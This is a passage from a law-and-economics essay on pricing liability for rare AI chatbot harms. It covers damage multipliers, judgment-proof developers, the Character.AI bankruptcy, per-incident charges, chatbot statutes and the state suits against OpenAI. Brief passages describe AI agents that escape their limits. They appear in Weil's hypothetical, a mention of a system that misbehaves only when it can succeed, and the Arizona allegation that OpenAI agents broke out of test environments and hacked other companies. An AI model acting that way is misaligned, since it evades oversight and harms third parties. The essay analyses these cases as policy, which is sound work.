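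As Dana stresses, the firm's behaviour depends on its own estimate of *p*. That estimate is likely to be better than a regulator's, because the developer can read its logs and the regulator usually cannot. The developer may also be able to change *p*. Suppose deleting transcripts after 30 days lowers the chance of proof from 2% to 1%. At ordinary damages of $5 million, deletion saves the developer an average of $50,000 per injury. At $250 million, it saves $2.5 million. Multiplying damages raises the firm's gain from concealment by the same factor as its gain from safety, so a law that relies on a multiplier needs rules about keeping records.

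### Punitive damages as the multiplier

American courts already have a way to charge more than the harm. Punitive damages are money that a jury awards on top of compensation, traditionally to punish malicious or reckless conduct. In a second work of 1998, *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*, Polinsky and Shavell argued that their proper job is to make up for the injurer's chance of escaping liability. The compensation is *h*, so the punitive part should be the remainder of h/p:

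punitive damages = h/p − h = h × (1 − p)/p

In Dana's example, the victim would receive $100 in compensation and $900 in punitive damages. On this view, courts should award no punitive damages for an outrageous act that everybody is sure to notice, such as a large oil spill, but might need to award a great deal for a merely careless act that usually stays hidden. Many people find that hard to reconcile with the idea of punishment, and juries do not seem to reason this way.

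Even a court that accepted the theory would struggle to estimate *p* case by case. One average multiplier for every case would be much easier to administer, but it can send the money for safety to the wrong place. Suppose that a developer's product causes two sorts of injury in equal numbers, each worth $5 million. In one sort, a transcript survives and the chance of proof is 20%. The other sort involves an agent that leaves no trace, and the chance is 1%. The average is 10.5%, so the uniform penalty is $5 million / 0.105, or about $47.6 million:

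| | Chance of proof | Expected penalty per injury | Harm per injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries with a transcript | 20% | $9.5 million | $5 million |
| Injuries without a trace | 1% | $0.5 million | $5 million |

The total is correct, at $10 million for each pair of injuries, but the developer would spend nearly twice as much as it should to avoid the visible injury and almost nothing to avoid the hidden one. Richard Craswell's 1999 article *Deterrence and Damages* examined the multiplier principle and its alternatives. Dana cites it for the related caution that detection is not enough for deterrence, because prosecution does not always follow.

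### The single-digit ratio

The US Constitution also limits the multiplier. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court reviewed a Utah award of $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages against an insurer that had refused to settle claims against a driver, Curtis Campbell. The Court struck down the punitive award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process. It added that when the compensation is already substantial, the limit might be a ratio of one to one. Utah's Supreme Court later set the punitive damages at about $9 million.

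Setting (1 − p)/p equal to 9 gives a proof probability of 10%, which is Dana's figure. A court that keeps to a ratio of nine to one can therefore apply the full multiplier only where at least one harm in ten leads to payment. At 2%, the formula gives $245 million in punitive damages on top of $5 million in compensatory damages, a ratio of 49 to one. A court that stopped at nine to one would award $50 million in all, and the developer's expected penalty would be $1 million, a fifth of the harm.

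The Utah Supreme Court had relied on an argument like the economists', citing testimony that State Farm would face punishment in at most one case in 50,000. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Four years later, in *Philip Morris v. Williams*, it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are not in the lawsuit. A multiplier does essentially that, since it charges the firm in one case for the victims who never sued.

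In *State Farm*, however, the Court repeated an earlier remark that a higher ratio might be justified where an injury is hard to detect. A family suing over a death linked to a chatbot could rely on that remark, although compensation for a death is usually large, which weakens the case for a high ratio. A legislature has more freedom than a jury, because the ratio governs punitive damages, while a fine that a statute sets in advance faces a looser test of gross disproportion. Lawmakers who wanted a multiplier of 50 would do better to write it into a civil penalty than to leave it to juries.

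### Charging in advance for a catastrophe

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil observes that some AI accidents could be so large that no company or insurer could cover them, and that in the worst cases no court would be left to hear the claim. The probability of proof for such an accident is effectively zero, so dividing by it does not give a usable penalty. Weil therefore proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages for smaller, survivable accidents with similar causes. Courts would not have to find malice or recklessness first.

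Suppose that an AI agent breaks out of its limits and does $10 million of damage, and that the same conduct carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. (Both figures are invented.) The expected loss from the disaster is:

$1,000,000,000,000 / 10,000 = $100,000,000

The court would add $100 million in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation. If each accident of this type carried the same risk, the developer would face the whole expected cost of the disaster before it happened.

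The main objection is that developers would learn to suppress small accidents without reducing the large risk. A filter that blocks clumsy misbehaviour would reduce the number of lawsuits, but it might do nothing about a capable system that misbehaves only when it can succeed. The firm would then pay less while the danger stayed the same, and the public would lose the warnings that small accidents provide.

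Weil responds by making the size of the award depend on how closely the two risks move together. The court should add a large sum if the precautions that would have stopped the small accident would also have made the disaster less likely, and little if they would not. That gives developers less reason to buy the cosmetic filter, but courts would need three numbers that nobody can measure well: the chance of the disaster, how much harm it would do, and how far a given precaution reduces its likelihood. Juries would probably hear expert estimates that differed by factors of a thousand. The ratio in the example is also ten to one, just past single digits, and a slightly larger estimate of the risk would push it much higher.

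The proposal adds less for ordinary rare harms, such as injuries from medical advice, because some of these harms reach the courts and the h/p formula already accounts for those that don't. But both approaches lead to very large awards against whichever firm happens to lose a case, and the firm has to be able to pay them.

### Firms with too little to lose

Steven Shavell, the economist who wrote with Polinsky, described this difficulty in 1986 in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A judgment-proof firm is one whose assets are smaller than what a court could order it to pay. Such a firm can lose everything it has, but nothing more. If its assets are *A*, the expected penalty for a harm is:

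p × (the smaller of s and A)

A firm's expected penalty cannot exceed p × A, where p is the probability that it is penalized and A is the value of its assets. Shavell showed that firms unable to pay in full for the harm they cause take too little care, engage in too much risky activity and have little reason to buy liability insurance.

Low proof probabilities make the problem much worse than it is for, say, a small chemical plant. With certain detection, a firm with $50 million could pay for ten injuries of $5 million each. At a proof probability of 2%, it cannot pay even one correctly sized penalty, which is $250 million. It expects to lose at most 2% of $50 million, or $1 million, for an injury worth $5 million. Turned around, the formula gives the lowest proof probability at which a firm can still face the full cost of a harm:

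p = h / A = $5 million / $50 million = 10%

For a small developer, then, better detection is worth more than a heavier fine.

An escalating schedule runs into the same wall. If the penalty starts at $50,000 and doubles each time, a firm with ten violations owes a total of:

$50,000 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = $51,150,000

A firm with $50 million is now insolvent, and the eleventh violation, priced at $51.2 million, costs its owners nothing more.

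### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI is a platform on which people talk to chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. It started in 2021 and reached a valuation of $1 billion in little more than a year. In 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families later sued too. The company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The filing listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The company's debts were more than $50 million, according to Law360's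 *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

It would be easy to tell this as the story of a company that lawsuits destroyed. The company's own account is more mixed. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quoted its chief executive, Colin Adams, on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) put high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The figures from Adams's declaration, which Bot Mutiny took from the news site 404 Media, suggest that the costs would have been enough:

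| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Spending on computing, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million a month |
| Losses as of August 2026 | $8–9 million a month |

Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that Character.ai said legal costs contributed to its bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that liability ruins AI companies, and better evidence of how little a penalty can matter to a firm losing $8 million a month. Such a firm may not exist by the time a court rules, and Garcia's case took more than a year to settle.

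Legal trouble lowered the price Character.ai could get. Its banker approached 28 potential buyers, got one unusable offer, and blamed unresolved litigation and regulation (Rijo, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*, 2026). By mid-November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had agreed to pay $10 million for the platform. It then won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's report on the sale (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property. Neither deal was final on 5 December. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close both deals around the end of the month.

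The two bids total a little over $52 million, for a business that investors had valued at $1 billion three years earlier. At $5 million per death, that would cover ten deaths if all the other creditors gave up their claims, but they will not do so.

Five of the families, including Garcia's, had agreed to settle earlier in 2026, before the bankruptcy. Google, which had taken back the two founders, was also a defendant in Garcia's suit, so those families had a solvent company to pursue. People with unsettled injury claims are in a weaker position. A bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and these people rank as unsecured creditors, behind lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy case. The October filings that Bot Mutiny read did not address how the court would treat the lawsuits.

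Claimants cannot count on the new owner either. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November contract also required the court to find that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" that took place before closing. The judge had not yet decided whether the final order would include that finding. Such terms lead buyers to pay more, and the extra money goes to the creditors, including injured people. But the product would continue under an owner with no record of violations, so a penalty schedule based on past violations would start again from zero unless its drafters had made the record transfer with the model.

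### Making somebody else pay

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer to judgment-proof firms, which cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. Most countries already require it of drivers. Shavell explains why a law has to require it. Without insurance, a developer with $50 million and a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of harm expects to lose 1% of $50 million, or $500,000 a year. Full cover would cost it at least 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year, mostly to cover harm that it would otherwise never have to pay for.

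If the law makes the developer buy the policy, what matters is whether the insurer can see how careful the developer is. Suppose that a $1 million safeguard would halve the chance of the harm:

| | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $250,000 | No |
| Full insurance, and the insurer adjusts the premium for care | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Full insurance, and the insurer cannot observe care | $0 | No |

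In the last row the victims receive their money, but the developer has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. Insurers deal with this by inspecting customers, leaving part of each loss with them, and charging more after a claim. For an AI developer, inspection would mean something like the tests for rare failures that Anthropic's researchers and others have been trying to make work, and those tests make errors.

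Insurers also have to be willing to sell the policy. They do best with losses that are frequent enough to estimate and independent of one another, as car crashes mostly are. Rare AI harms produce too few claims to set a premium with any confidence, and they are not independent, because one faulty model update can reach every customer of every business that uses the model on the same day. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers often exclude a new risk from general policies and then sell cover for it separately, so an exclusion doesn't prove that a risk is uninsurable. But a law requiring cover that nobody offered would amount to a ban on small developers. One possible compromise comes from the nuclear industry, where American reactor operators must buy a fixed amount of private insurance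 and then all contribute to a shared pool if an accident exceeds it. This also gives each operator a reason to worry about the others.

Lawmakers could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, or let victims claim against the investors and larger companies behind a small developer. Garcia tried the second approach by suing Google. Both would discourage some useful small firms as well as reckless ones, and making investors liable would make it more expensive for every startup to raise money, including those with a good record.

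### Sanctions other than money

Polinsky and Shavell also consider prison, and conclude that a government should use fines up to the limit of the offender's wealth before it imprisons anybody, because a fine only transfers money, whereas prison uses public money and takes years of the prisoner's life. Fines reach the limit of a company's wealth early, as Character.AI showed, so other sanctions become relevant sooner than the theory of fines might suggest.

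A regulator or court can order a developer to withdraw a model, restrict who may use it or submit to outside monitoring. These orders can remain in force after the developer becomes insolvent. American bankruptcy law stops governments from collecting most money judgments while a case is pending, but it generally lets them keep enforcing safety rules. A regulator or court can also impose personal penalties on executives, who still have something to lose when the company does not.

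State governments took roughly this course with Character.AI. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). They objected that the sale would transfer private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, without safeguards. By December the company was saying that no accounts of users under 18 would go to the buyer. Such a condition protects future users whatever the buyer's assets. But the November contract said that the court's order must not impose obligations the buyer had not accepted, so the states had to get their terms from the judge.

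An order to withdraw a chatbot also takes it away from the people it helps, and a regulator who is unsure whether it does more good than harm may hesitate to act. A fine at least leaves the decision to withdraw it with the developer, which must weigh the injuries against the value of the service.

### A $1 million cap

For the largest developers, the law limits penalties more than ability to pay does. California's law on frontier AI, the most capable general models, caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. The penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and they punish failures to publish and report, not injuries. Even for a developer at that threshold, the maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company expected to finish that year with annualised revenue above $20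 billion. At that rate it would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes.

Revenue is only a rough guide to what deters. Under the formula, whether $1 million is enough depends on the harm the breach does. Suppose a developer reports a dangerous flaw two weeks late, and a prompt report would have prevented every injury in those two weeks. At 300 injuries a year, the delay causes about 11.5 injuries, or some $58 million of harm. If the chance of catching the late report is 50%, the penalty should be about $115 million. At the same chance of detection, a $1 million fine is right for a breach that does $500,000 of harm, equivalent to a tenth of one injury.

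The cap could still work if each day or each unreported incident counted as a separate violation, or if publicity from the fine hurt the developer more than the fine itself. European data protection law avoids the problem by letting the maximum fine grow with a company's turnover. Character.AI would have fallen far below California's revenue threshold. Its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, so a $1 million fine would have cost it nearly six days of revenue. At that peak, it was spending more than its revenue on computing alone.

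## Charging a fixed sum for each incident

A penalty of $250 million per proven injury is more than most American courts would award and more than many developers own. A regulator could avoid both limits by charging a small sum for each bad reply, since bad replies are far more common than injuries. In the invented figures used so far, one bad reply in 10,000 leads to an injury valued at $5 million, so the average bad reply does $500 of harm. If the regulator could count bad replies, it could charge the developer $500 for each one without having to trace any injury to a chatbot.

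### A price on harm

Economists call this a Pigouvian charge, after Arthur Pigou, who set out the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. A firm tends to ignore harm it does to other people, such as damage from its chimney smoke. A charge equal to the average harm makes the firm count that harm as its own expense. The firm keeps whatever it saves by preventing harm, and nobody has to judge whether it was careful.

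Suppose that two developers each produce 100,000 bad replies a year. Firm A can prevent its bad replies for $200 each, while firm B would have to spend $800 each. At a charge of $500, A prevents all of its bad replies, and B pays $50 million and changes nothing. A rule ordering both firms to halve their bad replies would also prevent 100,000 of them, but at a higher cost:

Charge: 100,000 × $200 = $20 million

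Rule: (50,000 × $200) + (50,000 × $800) = $50 million

The regulator did not need to know either firm's costs to get the cheaper result. Preventing B's bad replies would cost more than the harm they do, although its decision to pay instead may look callous. The 50 million it pays each year also gives it a reason to find a cheaper method. The money normally goes to the treasury, so B's victims would need another route to compensation.

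The design depends on incidents that people can count, a known average harm and honest counts. These conditions are all hard to meet for chatbots. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a reply was bad. The $500 charge is based on a guess that one bad reply in 10,000 causes an injury. If the true figure were one in a million, the right charge would be $5. The developer holds the logs, so the regulator has to trust the developer's count or pay for a separate audit. If the count includes only one bad reply in five, the charge has to rise to $2,500.

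Harm also varies widely around the average. A bad reply to a teenager with a suicide plan may do hundreds of times more harm than a careless remark to a gloomy adult. If each incident carried a flat $500 penalty, the developer would remove whichever replies were cheapest to remove, however much harm they did.

### The Illinois fingerprint cases

Litigation in Illinois has shown how much the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation, even when the sum for each is fixed. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints, face scans and similar data. The law firm Sidley's account of the litigation, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026), gives the damages as up to $1,000 for a negligent violation and up to $5,000 for a reckless or intentional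 one. Claimants do not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

Latrina Cothron managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain White Castle, whose staff scanned a fingerprint to see their pay stubs and use the computers. She sued over the missing consent. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a claim arises each time a company collects or transmits the fingerprint, not only the first time. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 current and former employees. That is roughly $1.8 million per employee, or 1,800 scans each at $1,000. If the court had counted people instead, the figures would have been:

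Negligent: 9,500 × $1,000 = $9.5 million

Reckless or intentional: 9,500 × $5,000 = $47.5 million

The judges acknowledged the potential for "annihilative liability" but left the problem to the legislature. In August 2024 the state amended the Act so that repeatedly collecting the same identifier from the same person by the same method counts as one violation, with at most one recovery.

That removed the absurd totals but weakened the incentive to get consent. An employer that has scanned a worker's finger once without consent now owes that worker no further damages for the next thousand scans. Under the per-scan count, each day of delay in getting the consent form signed increased the damages.

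Legislators did not specify whether the new count covered lawsuits already under way, and several trial courts held that it did not. On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that it did. The judges classed the amendment as procedural because it changed what a court may award without changing what a company may do, and Illinois applies procedural changes to pending cases. They also stressed that the sums in the Act are maximums and that a judge may decline to award any damages. Illinois state courts could still interpret the statute differently.

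A price can change a firm's decision only if the firm knows the price when it decides. An Illinois employer choosing a time clock in 2015 could not know whether the thousandth scan would cost $1,000, nothing, or a sum that a judge would pick a decade later.

### Companion chatbots at $1,000 a violation

California and Oregon have since set the same $1,000 sum in their laws on companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares the wording of these laws with Washington's. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026, and Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect in January 2027. All three require operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human, though California and Oregon require this only where a reasonable person might think it is. All three also require a protocol for users who express suicidal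 thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service.

These laws impose duties on operators, and an injury alone does not breach them. In California and Oregon, a private claimant must prove both a breach and a resulting injury to recover the greater of the actual loss or $1,000 per violation. The fixed sum spares claimants from proving the size of their loss, but they must still prove that the breach caused it, which is harder. Washington's chatbot law sets no fixed sum and treats a breach as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's general consumer protection statute.

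Oregon's law does not define a violation, and it is also unclear what counts as one under California's "per violation" wording. Suppose a faulty update switches off crisis referrals for a month. In that time, 2,000 users express suicidal thoughts, each in five conversations, and each conversation has eight messages that should have triggered a referral. Suppose also that each user can show some injury, even if only distress, and that one missed referral in 10,000 leads to an injury valued at $5 million. The 80,000 missed referrals would then cause eight such injuries, or $40 million of harm.

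| Unit of violation | Violations | Bill at $1,000 each | Price that would match the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 80,000 | $80 million | $500 |
| Conversation | 10,000 | $10 million | $4,000 |
| Person | 2,000 | $2 million | $20,000 |

So $1,000 is twice the right price per message and a twentieth of the right price per person. Lawmakers could reach the right total with any of these units by setting the price to match, but the choice of unit would still affect the operator's incentives. Counting messages rewards an operator for cutting off long conversations with distressed users, while counting people gives it no reason to fix the fault quickly for users it has already affected.

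California requires operators to maintain a protocol, so a court might choose none of the three. It could treat the whole month as one violation, or find no violation if the operator had a sensible protocol that failed.

Operators in Oregon and Washington must also publish how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. From July 2027, operators in California must report their number to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post it online. These will be the first regular public counts of their kind, but they record the occasions when the safeguard worked and omit messages the detector missed. A rise could mean more users in distress, a better detector, or one that flags messages more readily. If a state charged operators for each referral, they would save money by detecting less.

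### The states' suits against OpenAI

State governments can seek fixed sums without waiting for an injured user to sue. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states share lawyers and that long passages of their complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe.

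The suits rest mostly on general consumer protection law, such as Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act and the Kansas Consumer Protection Act, both listed in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) treats Arizona's five counts as a guide to the suits that rest on consumer protection law alone. Two counts allege that OpenAI deceived consumers about ChatGPT by making false statements about matters such as its safety and suitability for teenagers, and by concealing design features that foster dependence. Two allege that it acted unfairly by selling an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks, and by offering unlicensed medical and legal advice. The fifth alleges that it failed to secure the test environments from which its agents broke out and hacked other companies. Arkansas adds claims of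 negligence, public nuisance and defective design, and Montana also sues under its privacy law.

Florida sued OpenAI first, on 1 June, and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The suit's ten counts include negligence and strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, and California sued in November over the Hugging Face hack, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

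The sums the states seek vary widely. The Arkansas figures come from Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026), the Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska figures from Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026), and the Florida figures from the state's complaint.

| State | Penalty sought per violation |
|---|---|
| Idaho | $5,000 |
| Florida | Up to $10,000, if wilful |
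| Arkansas | $10,000, plus $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person |
| Iowa | Up to $40,000 |
| Nebraska | $50,000 under its law on digital services for minors |

The penalties in Idaho and Nebraska differ tenfold for much the same conduct, which suggests that nobody derived these sums from an estimate of harm. No court has yet imposed any of them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company has built protections for different age groups and that no system is perfect.

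The states can seek these penalties without proving that ChatGPT injured any particular person, because the wrong they allege is deception. In the complaint by the Florida Attorney General (2026), a deceptive act is any statement, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The difficulty about relative risk does not arise, because the state has to show that OpenAI's claims about safety would have misled a sensible user, not that the chatbot caused a user's death. Wilfulness is also fairly easy to prove, because in Florida it covers a firm that should have known its conduct was deceptive.

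The unfairness counts require somewhat more. Florida argues that ChatGPT substantially injures consumers, that they could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that the product's benefits do not outweigh it. These claims are about users as a group, so survey data and a set of bad transcripts might support them. Florida's negligence and strict liability counts, by contrast, normally require proof that the product caused an injury.

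The deception counts are easier for the states to prove, but their penalties depend on the number of deceptions. A developer that honestly warned users about a dangerous chatbot might owe nothing under these counts, while one that exaggerated the safety of a harmless chatbot could owe a great deal. The definition of a single violation is also as unsettled as it was in Illinois. If 500,000 people in a state use ChatGPT, one misleading sentence on OpenAI's website could be one violation or 500,000. At $10,000 per violation, the penalty would be $10,000 or $5 billion.

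In earlier cases, judges have counted each communication as an incident. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 275,000 brochures, web page views, sales conversations and other communications. An appeals court later cut the total to $302 million because the state had no evidence of what sales staff had told doctors. The number of women injured by the implants was not part of the calculation.

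Most such cases settle, and in those the penalty per violation matters mainly as a threat. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of its social networks, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A lump sum that large hurts, but a developer cannot tell from it how much the next bad reply will cost.

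### Lowering the bill without lowering the harm

A developer can reduce a per-incident charge by making its product safer or by turning away the people most likely to be harmed. If the charge is $500 per bad reply, and one in a hundred conversations with users in crisis includes a bad reply, each of those conversations costs the developer an average of $5. A user who has one a week costs $260 a year, slightly more than a $20 monthly subscription brings in, and most users pay nothing. The cheapest option for the developer is to detect these users and close their accounts.

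By Pigou's reasoning, withdrawing the service from users would be justified if the service were worth less to them than the harm it does. But the developer is charged for the harm and is not paid when a user feels better after talking at three in the morning.

There is some evidence that firms withdraw under legal pressure. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, while families' lawsuits were pending. The company faced lawsuits and angry politicians rather than a fixed charge, so the case shows only the direction in which liability pushes firms. Some people favor withdrawal. Fortune reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, urged OpenAI in October 2026 to limit ChatGPT to adults until it has a safe product for teenagers. Whether this would make teenagers safer would depend on where they went instead, and some might well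 move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

A developer can also save money by keeping fewer records. American employers have a similar incentive with workplace injuries, which they must log, because a bad log can bring inspections and higher insurance premiums. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed occupational health practitioners in 2009, more than a third reported pressure to undertreat injured workers so that the injury would look minor or stay off the log. A chatbot developer would not need to pressure a doctor, because it could keep transcripts for less time or stop sampling them for review.

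Privacy law makes this hard to police. The states suing OpenAI for a penalty for each violation also accuse it of holding too much data. Arkansas says it keeps children's data for too long, according to Stan, and Iowa wants it to delete all the data it has collected from the state's residents, according to Radar Digital. Both states have good reasons, but deleting the data would destroy the only evidence of many bad replies. A law would have to require developers to keep a protected sample for auditors, and fine them more for hiding an incident than for having one.

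Billing for automatic alarms instead of confirmed cases would avoid the cost of human review. But when only one message in 10,000 is a true case, about ten alarms in eleven are false even with an excellent detector. The regulator could correct the total by cutting the charge from $500 to about $45 per alarm. The developer could then cut its bill by about nine-tenths by removing the false alarms, without preventing a single bad reply. It could do the same by making the detector less sensitive, as Ash's auditors did only to reduce their reviewers' workload. Or it could block whatever sets off the alarm, including a student's questions about a suicide in a novel.

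### When the developer expects less harm than the regulator

A developer might keep honest records, serve everybody and still respond too weakly to a charge because it does not believe that its product is dangerous. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study this case with a model of one developer and a population of *N* people. If the developer sells to μ people, each member of the population suffers harm of φ² × μ, so the total is:

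N × φ² × μ

Nobody knows φ² before release. If the developer and the regulator had the same expectation of it, a charge equal to the harm that actually occurred would lead the developer to test, release and withdraw products exactly as the regulator would wish. But the economists assume that developers are more optimistic than society, and an optimist expects a smaller bill:

N × (φ² the developer expects) × μ < N × (φ² the regulator expects) × μ

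Suppose a product would earn $300 million, and the regulator expects it to cause $600 million of harm while the developer expects $100 million. The developer releases it, expecting a $200 million profit. If the regulator is right, the developer eventually loses $300 million, but only after the harm has happened. Raising the rate does not always help, because a developer that expects no harm expects to pay nothing, however high the rate is.

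The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate. The developer in the example would not release if it had to pay $600 million before launch. An advance charge works less well for a product still in testing, because an optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable launch, so it runs a larger trial than the regulator would like. Correcting this requires a higher charge for optimists, but the regulator cannot observe which developers are optimistic, and all of them would claim to be worried if asked. A single rate is too low for the most optimistic developers and too high for the most cautious.

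Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users instead. If the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator allows a trial with a limited group, then either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw. The cap applies whether the developer is optimistic or pessimistic about the risk, so the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. In the model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome. It also still works when the developer can pay no more than its revenue, a limit that undermines charges levied after the harm.

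"Best" here means best by the regulator's estimate of the risk, so the result is only as good as that estimate. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the cap keeps a useful product from the public. The economists accept that charges on actual harm work well where developers know much more than regulators, the two sides disagree little and the law can make firms pay. A developer knows more than any regulator about its own failure rate, but neither knows much about whether a bad reply leads to a death, so developers have the most room to be optimistic there.

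A charge per bad reply avoids part of the problem. The regulator sets the $500 using its own estimate of how often a bad reply causes injury, so the developer doesn't have to agree with that estimate. The developer can still underestimate how many bad replies it will produce, but it can measure that number, and the first few bills would correct the mistake. A charge per injury would do little to correct a developer that underestimates its risk, because one or two provable injuries a year are too few to show what the true rate is.

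Limited trials also work better for some risks than for others. In the model, a trial is sure to reveal the risk once it reaches a certain number of users, though the economists allow that this number could be the whole population. A modest trial would reveal a flaw that shows up in one conversation in a thousand. It would not reveal that an injury affects 13 users per million instead of 10, because detecting that difference takes about 20 million users, more than most chatbots have even after full release.

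## Strict liability for harm caused

A charge for each bad reply depends on a regulator's estimate of the average harm per reply. Strict liability doesn't need that estimate, because the developer pays for the actual loss once someone proves it. Economists worked out decades ago how strict liability and negligence affect firms differently in simple cases.

### Careful firms and the harm that remains

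In *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell separated two decisions. A firm decides how much care to take each time it acts, and it also decides how much to act. For an AI developer, care is roughly what it spends on safety for each user, and activity is how many people it serves and in what settings. Suppose that an injury is worth $5 million and that the developer has these options:

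| Safety spending per user | Injuries per million users | Harm per user | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6 | $30 | $30 |
| $5 | 3 | $15 | $20 |
| $15 | 2 | $10 | $25 |

Spending $5 per user is best for society, because spending $15 would cost $10 more and prevent only $5 more harm. Under strict liability, the developer bears the full amount in the last column, so it chooses $5. Under negligence, if courts treat $5 as reasonable care, a developer that spends nothing owes $30 per user in damages and one that spends $5 owes none, so the developer again chooses $5. If every victim sues and wins, both rules produce the same level of care.

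But the careful developer still injures three people per million, which is $15 of harm per user. Under strict liability the developer pays that sum, and under negligence the victims bear it. Now suppose that the developer could offer its chatbot to another 10 million people and earn $12 a year from each, after all costs except damages:

Under negligence: 10,000,000 × $12 = $120 million gained

Under strict liability: 10,000,000 × ($12 − $15) = $30 million lost

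The developer expands under negligence, and 30 more people a year are injured. Shavell argues that courts cannot easily fix this by demanding more care, since the developer is already taking the right amount. They would have to decide how many people it should serve, which judges in negligence cases rarely do. The harm that remains despite proper care is minor for most products, but it may be nearly the whole problem for rare probabilistic harms, because a developer can do everything a sensible court would ask and still injure hundreds of people.

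Strict liability can also prevent worthwhile expansions, because the $12 counts only what the developer earns and leaves out any value users get beyond what they pay. If each user would have gained another $20 of such value, the expansion would have been worth having, but strict liability would have prevented it. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, responds to the complaint that strict liability inhibits innovation by pointing out that developers would pay only for harm they cause, so a system with more social value than social cost should still be profitable to build. That works if the developer can collect most of the value, but the developer of a free chatbot collects very little of it.

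Shavell also distinguished between firms that injure strangers and firms that injure their own customers. Customers who know how dangerous a product is will pay less for it or buy another, so the firm loses business even if it never pays damages. Strangers have no such influence. Chatbot users are customers, but they can hardly know about a risk of three in a million, so the developer loses very little business because of it.

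### Strict liability at a low proof probability

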